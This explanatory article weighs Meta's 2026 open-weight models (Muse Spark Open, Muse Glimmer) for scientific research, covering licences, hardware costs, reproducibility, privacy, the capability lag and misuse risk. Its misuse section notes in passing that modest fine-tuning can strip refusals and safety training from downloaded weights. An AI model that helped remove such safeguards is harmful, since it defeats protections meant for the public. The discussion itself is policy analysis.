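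The commercial terms for Muse Spark Open place few limits on scientists. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that anyone may adapt the model or build it into software for free if the product carries a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. A company that sells access to the model as an online service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, but this is unlikely to affect university laboratories. The ban on use in critical infrastructure could be more of a problem, for instance for an engineer who wants to use the model in power grid research.

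For most scientists, unpublished training data are a bigger problem than the licence. Readers can spot the overlap between UMA's training data and the Transition1x reactions only because OMol25 is public. Nobody outside Meta can make the same check for DINOv3 or Muse Spark Open. Meta publishes a summary of the training data for the closed Muse Spark, and AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) grades that summary section by section. But readers can't tell from a summary whether a particular test problem was in the training data.

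### Meta's return to open weights

Meta moved away from openness in April 2026 when it released Muse Spark, a model people could use only through Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first AI model without open weights, a clear break with Llama.

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to release some open models again and set out his reasons in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. His main argument is that the safest course is to spread powerful AI widely, so that people and institutions can check one another's power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same holds for business and computer security.

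Science is a fairly small part of the essay. Zuckerberg expects AI to test and refine hypotheses over weeks or months, and he mentions open models of cells and proteins from Biohub, a research institute he and Priscilla Chan support. He gives no evidence that scientists get better results from open models than from closed ones. Meta also has business reasons for its position. Nolan suggests the company may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

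Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day. According to Hugging Face (2026), the platform that hosts it, the model has 30 billion weights and uses Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that allows use in any field. Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark.

Meta was slower to commit to opening its larger models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would release the weights. Constantin adds that the European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some of its rules, but that the exemption does not cover the most powerful models. Meta therefore has little to gain under that law from opening its largest models.

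Muse Spark Open, a version of August's Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, followed on 15 October. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's own PyTorch team, says the open model shares a base model with version 1.3. So outsiders got something close to Meta's current technology after about two months.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance. A scientist who wants Meta's strongest model therefore has to use a closed one, though this doesn't break any promise in Zuckerberg's essay.

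### The cost of running Muse Spark Open

At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take up 408 gigabytes (GB), far more than the 16 or 32 GB of memory in an ordinary laptop. Muse Glimmer's weights would take up only 15 GB at the same precision, which is why it can run on a good laptop.

Muse Spark Open also contains many experts, but software can't merge them in advance as it does with UMA's, because a language model chooses experts separately for each token (a word or piece of a word). So all 408 GB must stay in memory, although each step uses only 42 billion weights, about a twentieth of the total.

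Meta ran the model on two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. One machine could just about hold the weights at 4 bits each, with roughly 100 GB left for the operating system and the text the model is working on. Two machines can hold them at 8 bits each, which takes 816 GB. Rounding weights to fewer bits loses some accuracy, so a laboratory should test the rounded version on its own problem before relying on the published scores.

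The speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read memory. Meta gives a figure of 1,200 GB a second. At 4 bits, the 42 billion active weights take up 21 GB, and the chip has to read them for every token it writes:

1,200 ÷ 21 ≈ 57 tokens a second

The real speed will be lower, but even half this speed is faster than anyone reads. It is still slow for long automated projects. An AI agent that writes 10 million tokens while trying out different analyses would need at least two days. A company's data centre can run hundreds of such agents at once.

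Assuming each Mac Studio costs $12,000, the pair would cost $24,000, as much as ten years of a $200-a-month chatbot subscription for one person. If ten people shared the machines for three years, the cost would be $800 per person per year, a third of the subscription price, before counting electricity and maintenance time. Running the model locally can therefore be cheaper for a busy group, but it makes little financial sense for one researcher who asks a few questions a day.

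### Which results needed the weights

For the six papers, the mathematicians used Meta's chat page and published their results nearly two weeks before anyone could download Muse Spark.

The X-ray work at the US national laboratories is at the other extreme. It needed downloadable weights both to comply with the rules on unpublished data and to fine-tune SAM 3. The camera system for babies with breathing tubes has a similar need because it is meant to work without an internet connection.

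The brain research needed open weights because TRIBE v2 and the second version of Brain2Qwerty both have existing language models built into them. A chat service that returns only text could not replace those models. The Brain2Qwerty team also used a closed model, Claude, as an assistant, which seems a sensible way to combine open and closed models.

Chemists could in principle use a closed version of UMA if a company ran the whole simulation on its own machines. If their software instead had to contact the company's server at each of the million steps in a nanosecond of motion, and each exchange took a tenth of a second, the exchanges alone would take 28 hours. The calculation itself would take about 17 hours for 1,000 atoms.

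Closed access would have made UMA much harder to check. A company that sold individual predictions might have charged a great deal for the outside test on more than a million alloy structures, or banned it in the terms of service.

### Privacy, repeatability and adaptation

Advocates of open models often start with privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. In the essay *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, Carly (2026) adds that researchers worry about the privacy of their own ideas. She cites the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who asked whether his sessions with an OpenAI coding tool had contributed to the company's solution of a famous problem. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that data from his use had helped improve its models, and later said such an influence was impossible in his case. Researchers who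 run a model on their own computers don't have to rely on a company's assurances about their data.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the policies of Meta's own chat service, Meta AI, also let the company train on nearly every interaction, although it recently added an incognito mode. A doctor working with patients' records would do much better to run Muse Glimmer on a hospital computer than to use the public chat page.

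But the difference in privacy between open and closed models is rarely absolute. Mozilla lists privacy compliance among the areas where closed models still lead, because their providers include compliance with laws such as HIPAA, the US law on health records, as standard. A hospital that runs its own model has to secure the computer itself. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models, almost as many as the 27% who named the cost of computing. Scientists also already use closed models on sensitive data. A team at the Australian National University is using Claude to analyse genetic sequencing data on rare diseases, according to ANU (2026).

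Open models also make analyses easier to repeat. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time, so a scientist who repeats an analysis a year later may get a different answer without knowing why. A downloaded model stays the same. For example, the mathematicians used versions 1.1 and 1.2 of Muse Spark, and version 1.3 came out before their papers did. Muse Spark Open is not an exact copy of version 1.2, because of the extra safety training.

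To repeat a result exactly, a researcher needs the model's weights, the software version, the number of bits per weight and the random seed. The seed matters because language models usually pick each token partly at random. Exact repetition is hardly important for a proof, but it is very important in a study that uses a model to sort 50,000 medical records, because a small change in the model could change which patients the study counts.

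The benefit of adapting a model is the easiest to measure. For example, further training DINOv3 on cell images produced measurable gains. There seem to be no comparable figures for how many privacy breaches local models prevent, or how many more studies people manage to repeat with open models.

Adapting a very large model would be expensive if every weight had to change. A common shortcut is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

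new W = W + B × A

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they have 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only those weights, and the laboratory can store them in a small separate file. The original model still has to fit in memory, so for most research groups the realistic choice is Muse Glimmer rather than Muse Spark Open. Companies can also offer fine-tuning of closed models, but the adapted model stays on their servers.

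### How far open models lag behind

Closed models are better on average, but not by much. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The research group Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months using a broader index.

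The length of task that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so open models' lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can do tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. When the closed model in Mozilla's comparison could do about 12 hours of work, an open one could do about seven. Both kinds have improved since, so the ratio is more useful than the hours. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

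The differences on some tests are larger than the average. In a test of professional knowledge work, the closed Claude Fable 5 led the open Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A scientist who wants a model to search hundreds of papers at once would notice that gap.

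Muse Spark Open isn't the strongest open model for every purpose. SiliconANGLE reports that in Meta's own comparison, it scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, while China's Kimi K3 scored 85. Muse Spark Open came first in a test of choosing the right software tools. Coding and choosing tools are useful skills for a research assistant, but neither test measures scientific judgement.

A four-month lag is shorter than most research projects, so it probably doesn't matter much for routine analysis. It could matter a lot to people racing for a new result, as with the ellipsoid theorem, which three other teams proved first. The lag applies to general language models. In public tests of interatomic potentials, open models, including FAIR's, are among the leaders, and if companies have better ones, they haven't made them public.

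### Free access to closed models

Scientists can use some closed models for free. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes the offer as a year of access roughly equal to the $200-a-month plan, and each participant can invite four collaborators. In November OpenAI raised the number to 200,000 researchers, according to OpenAI's *Science*. By comparison with Meta's October grants, which totaled $2 million, OpenAI's offer is worth up to $480 million at list price if all 200,000 get the same terms, although it will cost OpenAI much less.

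Anthropic gives researchers free credits worth up to $20,000, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* says $20,000 a month, which is probably a mistake. Applicants have to pass a biosecurity review, and researchers in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, can't apply. Since July the programme has also included a call for work on rare diseases (Anthropic, 2026), which are also the subject of Wolfgang Pernice's DINO project at Columbia. Anthropic has larger partnerships with two prominent biology institutions, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

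These programmes weaken the argument that science needs open models because of their price. For a biologist with no computing budget, a free account with one of the best models is more useful than a 408 GB download. But OpenAI's programme lasts only through 2027 and, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, is limited to selected institutions. By the time the free year ends, a laboratory may have built its methods around the product.

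Fernando Pérez, a scientist at Berkeley, objects to that kind of dependence. Carly quotes him calling the big models "complete overkill for many, many real-world tasks" and saying he has no interest in a future in which science pays a subscription to one company. Carly agrees with much of this but admits that anyone who has used Claude Opus 5.5 may find it hard to go back to a weaker local model.

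OpenAI surveyed more than 1,800 scientists, but all of them use ChatGPT, so the survey can't show how many scientists prefer open models. Mozilla surveyed software developers and found that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. But developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools rather than to weaker models. Mozilla has campaigned for open technology for decades, so its admission that open models are harder to use is more persuasive than its figures in their favour. Scientists probably use both kinds as well, and many have less technical help than a software company does.

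### The risk of misuse

The strongest objection to open weights is that misuse is harder to prevent. A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can do none of this with a model that someone has downloaded. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

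This worry is about general language models, which can guide a person through unfamiliar laboratory work, and about models that design biological molecules. It hardly applies to most of FAIR's scientific models. DINOv3 can't produce instructions for growing a virus, and an energy estimate from UMA is a very small part of what someone would need to make a chemical weapon.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company is supposed to judge this. In chemistry and biology it names three outcomes to prevent:

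- People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled groups obtain weapons as harmful as the worst existing ones.
- Highly skilled groups develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

Testers look for abilities that could contribute to harm, such as PhD-level knowledge of a relevant field or explaining technical papers to non-experts. Many useful science assistants have such abilities, so finding them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Uplift studies provide stronger evidence. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary sources such as the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that needs similar skills.

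Meta then rates the model's risk before adding any safeguards. If the model could "substantially contribute" to one of the outcomes, it is rated high, and Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. This is reasonable for a closed model, but the rating before safeguards is what matters for an open one, because an attacker can remove the safety training. An open model rated moderate from the start is therefore much safer to release than one that needed safety training to reach that rating.

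In its October announcement, Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release under its current framework. It also says the model has "strong safeguards", and the PyTorch team says the extra training makes it more robust against misuse. It isn't clear from either statement whether the risk was already moderate before that training. Meta put detailed results in the model's documentation and said a full evaluation report would follow. In the framework, Meta promises such a report "in a timely manner" with each release. Ideally, outside experts would see it before the release, because Meta can't take the model back if they find a mistake.

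Zuckerberg answers the biological objection in his essay by noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants governments to approve new treatments faster. If harmful cases do appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

His best point is about materials. Making a pathogen takes materials as well as knowledge, and controls on equipment and synthetic DNA would work against the users of any model, open or closed. The historical argument is weaker. Attacks may have been rare partly because few people have both the skill and the wish to kill, and a capable model could supply the skill. Adjusting the strategy later also wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded.

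He also argues that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and that open models help defenders. A recent computer security incident, in which Hugging Face relied on open models to patch weaknesses, supports his argument. Biology is less favourable to defenders because a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, whereas a company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day.

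Supporters of open weights also reply that Muse Spark Open adds little to the danger because strong Chinese models are already available for download. That is probably true of this release, given how it compares with Kimi K3. But every developer can justify a release by pointing to the one before it, and the argument gives no reason to stop releasing models at any level of capability. It also doesn't apply to a model clearly ahead of all others, which may be part of why Meta is keeping Muse Wonder closed.

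The essay offers one safeguard inside the company. Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them, whereas under the framework, executives decide. The change should help somewhat, but how much depends on whether the directors would overrule Zuckerberg, who calls Meta a "founder-controlled company".

### Biohub and the price of open data

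In biology, good data are probably scarcer than good models. On 7 October Biohub announced a $1.8 billion programme to measure how cells respond to change and to train models on the results. Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, breaks down the money:

| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurements, modelling and computing |
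| US National Institutes of Health | More than $500 million | Datasets that earlier federal funding paid for |
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring tools, $100 million for outside research |
| Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | $300 million between them | Joining the programme as commercial funders |

The health institutes' share is the value of existing data. Preparing those data for AI is worthwhile, but excluding that share leaves about $1.3 billion in new commitments. The three companies provide a little under a quarter of that amount.

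The datasets will become public, but the commercial funders get exclusive access for the first year. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, defends this, saying there has to be "some incentive for commercial players". Companies that got nothing in return might well collect their own data and never share them. But the public and a charity are paying most of the cost, and Zuckerberg both backs Biohub and heads one of the companies that get the data early.

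A university group that wants to train its own model on the new measurements will start a year behind Meta and Google DeepMind, nearly three times the current lag between open and closed language models. After that year it will have the training data, which Meta's open-weight language models don't provide. It could check what a model learned from, correct errors, and train a different model if the companies' versions are wrong.
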